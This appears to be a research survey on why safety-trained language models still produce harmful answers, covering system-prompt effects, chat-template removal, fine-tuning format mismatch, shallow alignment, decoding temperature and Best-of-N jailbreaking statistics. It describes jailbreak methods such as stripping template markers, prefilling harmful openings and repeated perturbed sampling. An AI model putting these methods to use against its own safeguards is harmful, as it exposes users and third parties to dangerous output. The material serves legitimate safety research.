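The largest recent test comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They tested 13 models under 72 system prompts while keeping the requests the same. The prompts covered eight priorities (such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification) at three levels of detail. Ten of the models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

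A prompt that raises refusals of unsafe requests may have made the model better at recognizing them, or just quicker to refuse anything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones that it refuses. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is safe.

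System prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that favored answering and 0.302 under prompts that favored refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that favored refusing. By the formulas, a model with the average d′ of about 2.37 would refuse 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones at a c of 0.553, and 81% and 7% at 0.302. More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those that said what to do in uncertain cases, with no reliable change in d′. d′ varied far more between models than between prompts.

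The analysis counts clarifying questions and offers of safe alternatives as non-refusals. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was given only the answers. Its labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 answers overall, and more often on those the human labeled refusals (18 of 21).

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the 13 models, but because of cost they each answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests in this analysis. The set shared by all the models had only 8 unsafe requests, so one changed answer would move the refusal rate on those requests by 12.5 points. The main statistical tests also exclude the condition with no system prompt, so they show that the wording of a prompt matters but not what happens without one.

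*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares models with and without a system prompt about safety. Its harmful requests become apparent only when the model combines pieces of information from a long text. A system prompt that asked the model to consider the harm of the combined information made all three tested models substantially safer. Its effect on wrong refusals of harmless requests differed by model.

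There is little other direct evidence on recent models. Larsen's four models had no system prompt and still complied in only about 6% of their answers, so most of their refusals of plain harmful requests came from the weights. But Larsen did not also test them with a system prompt, and neither study of system prompts establishes how much the largest commercial models depend on one to refuse.

### Removing or replacing the chat template

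Removing the template has a much larger effect on some models. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent the 520 AdvBench requests to four open-weight models in four formats: the model's own template, no template markers, the template of Vicuna (an early open chat model), and ChatML (OpenAI's format). The table gives the ASR according to Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text.

| Model | Own template | No markers | Vicuna's template | ChatML |
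| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | – | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

When the chat template's markers were removed, Llama 3 went from giving no harmful answers to giving them on half the requests, with the same weights and requests. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 through an API, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.3% to 76.9%. The Gemini and Claude APIs did not let customers remove the markers.

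Using another model's chat template reduced safety far less than using no template. Llama 3 kept nearly all its refusals with both borrowed templates, and Mistral was safer with them than with its own. Vicuna was the exception and lost about as much safety with ChatML as with no template.

The choice of judge matters a lot here, because a model without a template may ramble or continue the user's text. Besides using a classifier, Jiang and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. By that count, Vicuna's attack success rate without markers was 90.6%, more than twice the classifier's figure.

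They also measured the change in probability directly. Removing the markers multiplied the probability of a harmful answer's first words by about ten billion, on average across 50 requests. The ASR is a better guide to practical risk, because a few extreme cases can dominate an average of ratios, and a probability can grow that much and still be small.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed parts of the template one at a time. They tested three small models on HarmBench:

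| Model | Full template | No sequence or turn markers | No role markers | Request only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Llama became less safe as more was removed, while Gemma changed little. Qwen was least safe when the template lacked only the role markers, so a software bug that drops one kind of marker could do more harm than leaving out the whole template. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, leaving out the chat template raised the ASR by 4 to 9 points, so the size of the effect depends on the requests as well as the model.

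These three models date from 2024. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples from a newer one, the safety-trained reasoning model STAR-1, which refused harmful requests with its chat template and complied without it. These examples show that the problem can still occur in a reasoning model, but not how often it does.

### Fine-tuning in one template and testing in another

Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data, and even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Lyu and colleagues found that the damage depends on whether the text around the request is the same in fine-tuning and in use. They fine-tuned models on GSM8K or on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and tested them on DirectHarm4. The column headings show whether the Llama 2 safety prompt was present in fine-tuning and then in testing.

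| Model and data | Absent, absent | Present, present | Absent, present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, GSM8K | 11.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 22.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, OpenOrca | 36.3% | 21.5% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards was safest in all three cases. Lyu and colleagues call this "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It loses some of the benefit of fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 30.0% on math this way, compared with 33.5% when the prompt was present throughout.

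On GSM8K, using the safety prompt in both training and testing made the model less safe than never using it. A plausible reason is that every training example pairs the prompt with a helpful answer, so the model learns to answer when it sees that prompt. Testing with a differently worded safety prompt didn't fully restore safety. Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is still poorly understood.

Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the math data brought the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 close to zero, even when the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and testing. However, the added requests resembled those in DirectHarm4. On 100 harmful requests written to look like math problems, the ASR was 12%, compared with 4% when the prompt was present only during testing.

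Budathoki and colleagues saw a similar pattern in distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's probabilities. They distilled models on about 15,000 harmless instructions, then tested them in the standard chat template. Gemma-2-2B's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when they distilled it with the template, but only to 19.2% when they distilled it without.

They suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it. Their own cross-tests show a catch. When they tested the Gemma model distilled without the template in the same plain format, its ASR was 41.0%, compared with 19.9% for the original model. Llama and Qwen also kept roughly their original SORRY-Bench rates in the chat template but lost 13 to 15 points in the plain format. So the training had mostly moved the damage to a format that the standard test doesn't cover, and anyone who downloads the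 model can use that format. (Llama's HarmBench results don't fit: its ASR rose by 17.6 points in the chat template and fell slightly in the plain format.)

### Format or instruction?

The format explanation accounts well for the template results. Llama 3 stopped refusing half of the requests when the markers were removed, even though this took away no instruction, and fine-tuning damaged refusals most in the format used for the fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues also trained Vicuna on altered formats, which reduced its ASR without markers from 40.4% to zero but somewhat lowered its general quality. But refusals can't depend on the exact markers from training in most of these models, since Llama 3 kept nearly all of its refusals with foreign templates. For many models, text that is recognizably a conversation seems to be enough to preserve refusals.

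The instruction explanation fits the system-prompt results better than the format explanation does. Lyu and colleagues note that developers may have done the original safety training of Llama 2 and Mistral without a safety prompt. If so, adding one makes the input less like the training data, and the format explanation predicts fewer refusals, but Llama 2 refused more. Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that the direction of the effect follows the prompt's content.

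Some rules can't be in the model's weights, such as an operator's decision to limit a banking assistant to banking. *OffTopicEval* (2025) added paragraphs to the system prompt and measured how often models refused such off-topic requests, which needn't be harmful. Qwen-3 30B's refusals of disguised off-topic requests rose from 2.5% to 23.5%, but for some models the benefit leveled off or reversed with very long prompts. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) used a system prompt listing kinds of harmful requests to elicit refusals from "uncensored" models, which other developers had altered to stop refusing.

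A safety instruction can also partly make up for a missing template. When Jiang and colleagues added a safety reminder to Vicuna's system prompt, its attack success rate without template markers fell from 40.4% to 16.3%, still well above the 3.7% it had with its normal template and no reminder. A cleaner test would run the same requests on the same models, with and without the template, under each of three system prompts (none, a neutral one, and a safety prompt of the same length as the neutral one).

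## Why can a safety-trained model still produce a harmful answer?

Without its chat template, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to half of the test requests, although its weights hadn't changed. Safety training had therefore made those answers rare but hadn't removed the model's ability to give them. The probability of harmful answers that remains after safety training is called the residual probability, and decoding settings can raise or lower it. Researchers have four main explanations for why it isn't zero. All four can apply to the same model, but they account for different amounts of risk.

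### A softmax never gives zero

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every possible answer, including harmful ones, has a nonzero probability too, though it can be tiny. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest has a probability of at most about 1 in 500 million at T = 1.

This explains why the residual isn't exactly zero, but not why harmful answers are far more common than random letters, since it applies equally to both. Truncation tests the explanation. Howard and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8. On harmful requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding, 4.3% of its answers at T = 1.0 were still coherent non-refusals. Every token in those answers ranked among the 20 most likely at its step, so the answers didn't come from the far tail of the distribution.

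### What a penalty for change leaves behind

If developers used reinforcement learning only to maximize the scores of a reward model (the model that rates the answers), the chat model could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. They therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the version from the supervised stage, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For a request x, training looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximizes

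E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model's distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the optimum step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability is zero:

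r(x,y) − β [log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + 1] + λ = 0

Only the reward and the ratio of probabilities differ between answers. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The exponential is always above zero, so the optimum keeps every answer that the reference model could give.

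Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, and every harmful answer earns the same reward, which is lower than the reward for refusing by some gap. The ratio of harmful answers to refusals starts at 0.25, and training multiplies it by exp(−gap/β).

| Reward gap | Harmful answers | About one answer in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 5 |
| 2β | 3.3% | 31 |
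| 5β | 0.17% | 600 |
| 10β | 0.001% | 88,000 |

A smaller β increases the effect of the same gap. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a very large β keeps the model close to the reference, and as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference supports. Developers can also repeat the training with the latest model as the new reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, k such rounds are equivalent to dividing β by k. In the example, after two rounds with a gap of 5β, a harmful answer would still have about a 0.001% chance.

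Real rewards are less uniform, and this may matter more than β. Suppose the gap is 10β for most harmful answers, but the reward model wrongly scores 1 in 100 of them as highly as a refusal. The residual is then about 0.25%, more than 200 times the figure in the table. Nearly all of it comes from the misjudged answers, so lowering β would hardly reduce it.

The formula also poorly predicts the residual that an actual training run leaves. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective. The objective's value is also nearly the same for a small residual as for none. At a gap of 5β, moving from the reference model to the exact optimum improves the objective by about 0.78β, and a model that always refuses would score only 0.0017β below the optimum. An imperfect training run could easily end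 with several times the predicted residual, or a fraction of it. The formula therefore shows that the optimum of penalized training has a nonzero residual, but the actual residual has to be measured.

### Training corrects the answers it samples

Reinforcement learning can penalize a harmful answer only if the model produces it during training. If such an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 samples is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 samples. But a service that receives a million such requests would give about 100 of these answers.

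Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that as a model learns to open with a refusal, it samples harmful openings less often, until it almost never does. Training then hardly penalizes what the model would write after a harmful opening.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a more general version of this. The expected gradient for an input, which is the average push that training gives the model's weights, is close to zero when the rewards of the model's answers barely vary. In the two-outcome example, the standard deviation of the reward is the gap times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a harmful answer. That is 0.4 times the gap when p is 20%, but only 0.01 times when p is 1 in 10,000. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the whole batch's gradient rather than each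 input's separately, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes very little compared with others. Applying this result to refusals is an inference, but the calculation is the same for any behavior that has become rare.

Other kinds of training depend less on sampling. Supervised training raises the probability of refusal directly, even if the model never produces a harmful answer during training, although the training signal also weakens as that probability nears 100%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and developers can choose rejected answers that the model would almost never write.

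Researchers could separate the effect of sampling from that of the penalty by training copies of one model with different values of β and different numbers of samples. If the penalty is what keeps some probability on harmful answers, lowering β should reduce that probability. If the probability remains because harmful answers rarely come up in the training samples, lowering β would help little, and developers would need to add such answers to the samples deliberately.

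### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal, and that the rest of the refusal then follows almost automatically. They tested this on 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

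They then supplied refusal openings to the base models, which have had no safety training. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

With the first five words of each answer supplied, the base models were nearly as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests with no words supplied. Text that begins with an apology and "I cannot" rarely goes on to help, so a model can look safe after training that changes little beyond its first words.

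To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model. They first had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the request and the answer's preceding tokens, and computed the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

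A small calculation shows why this matters for decoding. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 50% to 0.1% and changes nothing else. The whole answer is now 500 times less likely. But if a random draw happens to pick that first token, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as it was before safety training. (A user who can write the start of the answer doesn't even need the random draw.)

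Divergence would probably decline somewhat over the course of an answer even with deeper safety training, because any two competent models tend to agree on the next word once the earlier text has narrowed the options. But the measure can still detect deeper changes. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on answers that return to a refusal partway through, divergence at later tokens rose considerably.

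Fine-tuning experiments separately suggest that a model's safety depends mostly on the first few tokens of its answer. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. When the same attack was run with a penalty on changes to mainly the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. The penalty should have helped less if safety depended heavily on later tokens.

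### Is the shallowness inevitable?

Two papers trace the pattern to the way language models learn. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that a base model already continues a refusal once one has begun. The later tokens of a training refusal are therefore easy to predict and produce small gradients, so most of the learning happens at the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) claims more broadly that early tokens receive stronger gradients in all such training because they influence every later prediction.

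The effect of safety training doesn't have to be concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, because some methods reach deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a staged method that the paper proposes. Even standard DPO had some effect well past the opening, so it would be an overstatement to say that safety training affects only the first few tokens.

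*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before replying. The trained model differed from the untrained one throughout the assessment, with the difference peaking near the decision token and fading afterwards. Overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, so safety still depended partly on a short stretch of text, which training had moved from the refusal's first words to the decision.

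A model can also continue a harmful answer even when its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. A simple classifier could use the activations at those tokens to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. The term "shallow" is therefore a better description of how the model uses this information than of the information it has.

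### Refusal is readable before the first word

Howard and colleagues looked for signs of refusal even earlier, at the last token of the prompt. They trained a simple classifier on the activations there to predict whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. Its AUROC was 0.992 to 0.996 across their seven models, which means it scored a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time.

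These figures are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the same 500 requests that helped to select which layer to read. The requests were also plainly worded, so a classifier that recognized harmful topics would predict most refusals without detecting any decision to refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, information about the kind of harm was already present at the first of the 28 layer blocks.

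The words of the refusal appear late in the computation. Howard and colleagues examined 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers. The word "sorry" first became the top prediction at block 22 or 23. They note that this doesn't identify the point where the refusal is determined.

They then sampled Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 91 harmful requests that it refuses under greedy decoding. At T = 2, 57% of the samples began with the same four tokens as the greedy answer, 19% began with a different known refusal opening, and 24% matched no known refusal opening. Many of the unmatched answers were probably still refusals, since the judges found coherent non-refusals at a rate of only 6.2% on the larger set of requests. High temperature therefore often changes this model's usual opening, as Qi and colleagues' explanation predicts,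 but usually doesn't make it comply.

Refusal does appear to weaken inside the model when this happens. Howard and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, to follow one late-layer feature associated with refusing. It was active at 48.7% of the first four positions at T = 1 and at 41.4% at T = 2. Comparison features unrelated to refusal hardly changed between the two temperatures. The refusal feature was active at 56.1% of these positions in samples that repeated the greedy opening and at 26.3% in samples that refused in different words. But Howard and colleagues chose the feature partly because it was active when the model used known refusal phrases, so the drop may reflect the change of wording more than a weaker tendency to refuse.

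### Temperature acts on tokens, not on whole answers

Text-generation software applies temperature at each token and rescales the probabilities before moving to the next one. This differs from applying temperature directly to the penalty formula's probabilities for whole answers. Raising those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them would turn β into βT, so T = 2 would double the penalty and halve the reward's effect.

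*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the two procedures differ. If p(y) is the probability of a whole answer at T = 1, then

temperature at each token: p(y)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

whole answers rescaled: p(y)^(1/T) / Z

Z is the same for every answer, but each Z_t depends on the tokens chosen so far, so the product of the Z_t usually differs between answers.

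In the earlier example, the first token is "refuse" with probability 99% or "comply" with probability 1%. Suppose "refuse" always leads to the same stock refusal, while "comply" leads to one of 100 equally likely answers. The table gives the total share of compliant answers.

| T | Temperature at each token | Whole answers rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 50.1% |

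At T = 2, whole-answer rescaling raises the probability of each of the 100 rare answers separately, and together they become more likely than the refusal. Token-level temperature treats "comply" as one option with a 1% chance, however many answers follow it. Below T = 1, the effect reverses. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that whole-answer rescaling then favors tokens with a few very likely continuations, while a low token-level temperature can favor tokens with many unlikely ones.

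The example is plausible because Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals under greedy decoding with the same words, while a harmful answer can be written in many ways. For requests like this, a high temperature does less damage and a low temperature gives less protection than the whole-answer calculation suggests.

Token-level temperature, however, is applied again at every step. Suppose a refusal needs four specific tokens, and at T = 1 each has a 99% chance against a single alternative. The model then produces all four 96% of the time at T = 1 and 68% of the time at T = 2. Howard and colleagues found that in a real model, many of the alternatives lead to a differently worded refusal.

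### Can some prompt elicit any behavior?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that even a 0.001% chance of a harmful answer to a single request leaves a model vulnerable. They prove that, within their framework, some prompt can bring out any behavior with a non-zero probability, and that longer prompts make the behavior more likely.

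They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, with a small weight α on the bad one. Each sentence that the bad component would be much more likely to write shifts the mixture toward it, in the same way that evidence shifts a belief in Bayes' rule. If the two components differ by at least d per sentence, measured as a KL divergence, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

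[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / d

Here ε is the gap between the model's average behavior and the bad component's level. Because of the logarithm, making the bad component rarer is a weak defense. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, a component with a weight of 1 in 100 million needs a prompt of about 4.4 sentences. Making it another 100 million times rarer adds only 3.7 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common safeguards. A protective system prompt raises the attack prompt length that guarantees success roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating n answers and returning the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/d to that length, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers at d = 5. They also note that greedy decoding and top-p don't help against these attacks, because the whole distribution has shifted toward the bad behavior and the most likely tokens are bad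 ones.

The proof assumes that the bad component behaves badly on average after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. The non-zero probabilities that the softmax produces don't guarantee either condition. A model that occasionally starts a harmful answer but then reliably returns to refusing might have no such component. Shallow safety training makes the assumption more plausible, since a model trained that way tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started one.

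Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their framework gives every sentence a fixed behavior score, and the guarantee covers only the next sentence, while a dangerous answer may need many correct ones. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so in its place they used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts drawn from this copy shifted the original model's behavior after about three sentences, close to the prediction. But the behaviors tested were disagreeableness and anti-immigration statements, which are much easier to produce than working instructions for something dangerous.

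In the same experiments, the estimate of d was about five times as high for the chat model as for its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through a separate statistical argument that also relies on assumptions about the model and its training data. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether every possible output of a network has some input that produces it, without using probabilities. The answer depends on the weights as well as the architecture, since an attention layer whose value weights are all zero can only output zero.

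Even when such a prompt exists, an attacker has to find it and fit it within the length the model accepts. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights that nobody adjusts while it runs. They conclude that developers should work on methods that control the model during generation, which the proof doesn't rule out.

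## How does the risk grow when a request is sampled many times?

If a plain request still has some chance of producing a harmful answer, a user can get one by repeating the request, without a specially built prompt. The elicitation probability p is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed request is harmful. For a user who keeps trying, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one harmful answer in N attempts.

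### From one request to a test set

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has probability p of yielding a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in N independent attempts is roughly N times p while that product is small, so the risk at first grows in proportion to the number of attempts. When p is 0.1%, the chance is about 1% in ten attempts, 50% in 693, and 63% in 1,000.

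ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all requests in a test. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001, for a mean of 0.0505. The last column gives ASR@N if every request had p = 0.0505.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | ASR@N of the mixed set | ASR@N if all p = 0.0505 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% | 33.1% | 40.4% |
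| 100 | >99.9% | 9.5% | 54.8% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 63.2% | 81.6% | ~100% |

The two sets have the same attack success rate with one attempt per request, but at 100 attempts their rates differ by 45 points. With more than one attempt, the mixed set always has the lower rate, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p (Jensen's inequality). Howard and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B showed the same effect. To predict ASR@N, a tester needs to know how p varies between requests, especially how many requests have a very small p.

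### Estimating ASR@N from stored answers

Suppose a tester has M stored answers to a request, of which k are harmful. Putting k/M into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average, again because of the convexity. An unbiased estimate is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from the M stored ones, and C(M − k, N) is the number of those choices that contain no harmful answer. With M = 100, k = 2 and N = 10, the ratio C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 80.9%, so the estimate is 19.1%. The simpler method gives 18.3%. If fewer than N of the stored answers are harmless, every choice includes a harmful one and the estimate is 100%.

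Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, credit this estimator to a 2021 paper on code generation by Mark Chen and colleagues. They point out that it works only when M is at least N. It also gives 0% for any request with no harmful answer among the M answers, whatever the true p is.

The sampling settings also have to allow answers to differ between attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one part of their own test had sent the same text 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the stored answers were in effect one attempt repeated. They recommend checking the number of distinct answers per request divided by the number of attempts, N. After they raised the temperature to 1.0, this ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio isn't always a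 sign of a mistake, since a filter that blocks a request returns the same canned refusal every time.

### The Best-of-N experiments of 2024

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which sent each of 159 HarmBench requests to each model up to 10,000 times at temperature 1. Each attempt made small random changes to the request's characters, and sampling stopped at the first harmful answer. A classifier based on GPT-4o flagged harmful answers, and people then checked them.

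Within 10,000 attempts, attacks succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. Many of the successes came early, with GPT-4o at 50% and Claude at 41% after 100 attempts. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The way the success rate rises with the number of attempts has had more influence on later work.

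Hughes and colleagues fitted it with

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Claude's two figures imply that a is about 3.2 and b is about 0.28, which would give an ASR of 63% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Once ASR is near 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, the share of requests that are still "unbroken", meaning they haven't yet yielded a harmful answer. Every tenfold increase in attempts then shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor.

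Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the attack success rate for text at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final success rate.

Hughes and colleagues also sent the original requests 500 times without changes, at temperatures 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the varied requests had 3.5 times the attack success rate (ASR) of plain resampling on two of the strongest models and 22 times its ASR on the third. After 500 attempts, the varied requests had ASRs of 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 56% and 68% on the other two. (The paper's text assigns the 56% to GPT-4o and the 68% to Claude, but these look swapped, because curves through each model's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts give about 56% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o.) Plain resampling therefore reached only about 7%, 2.5% and 19%, respectively.

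At temperature 0, plain resampling gained almost nothing over 500 attempts, as expected when the model returns nearly the same answer each time. The varied requests still worked, though their ASR@10,000 was lower than at temperature 1, by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Greedy decoding thus removes most of the risk from a user who repeats a request word for word, but much less from one who rewrites it.

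Wordings that had produced a harmful answer once did not do so reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again at temperature 1, they got a harmful answer 46% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time from Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, most wordings either kept working or kept failing. Each attempt therefore samples a wording and then an answer.

### Where a power law could come from

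For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* using data from Hughes and colleagues, where individual requests followed exponentials while most of the averages across requests followed power laws.

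Their explanation is the spread of p between requests. Suppose that near zero the density of p is C p^(b−1). For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so the unbroken share after many attempts is about

∫ e^(−Np) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

The substitution u = Np takes N out of the integral. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. After N attempts, most of the unbroken requests have p below about 1/N. With b = 0.3, the share of requests below that threshold halves each time N grows tenfold, so the unbroken share halves too. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of p has this kind of tail.

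This accounts for the exception in the 2024 data, Llama 3 8B, whose failures fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the faster fall to every request succeeding at least once within the sampling budget, which left no tail of very hard requests. The judge may have contributed by counting some failed attempts as successes. After people removed false positives, Hughes and colleagues reported a 94% success rate for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so there may have been a few hard requests.

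The tail is the hardest part of the distribution to measure. With 100 answers per request, requests with a p of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 will both usually produce zero successes. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to the counts, so that the number of requests with zero successes determines how much probability lies below the measurable range. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve.

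### Extrapolating with SABER

Feng and colleagues build on the same idea in an estimator called SABER. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1). Averaging (1 − p)^N over it gives an exact formula, which for large N becomes

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α)

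This is a power law with b = α. For α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the bracket is about 1.69, so ASR@N is about 73% at N = 100 and 89% at N = 1,000. The mean p is 9.1%. If every request had that p, 100 attempts at each would almost certainly break all of them.

To use the formula, a tester first collects n answers per request and finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Feng and colleagues deliberately avoid calculating k/n for each request first, because a request with no success in 100 attempts would then count as impossible to break. Their most accurate version starts from the measured ASR@n and takes only α from the fit:

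ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/N)^α

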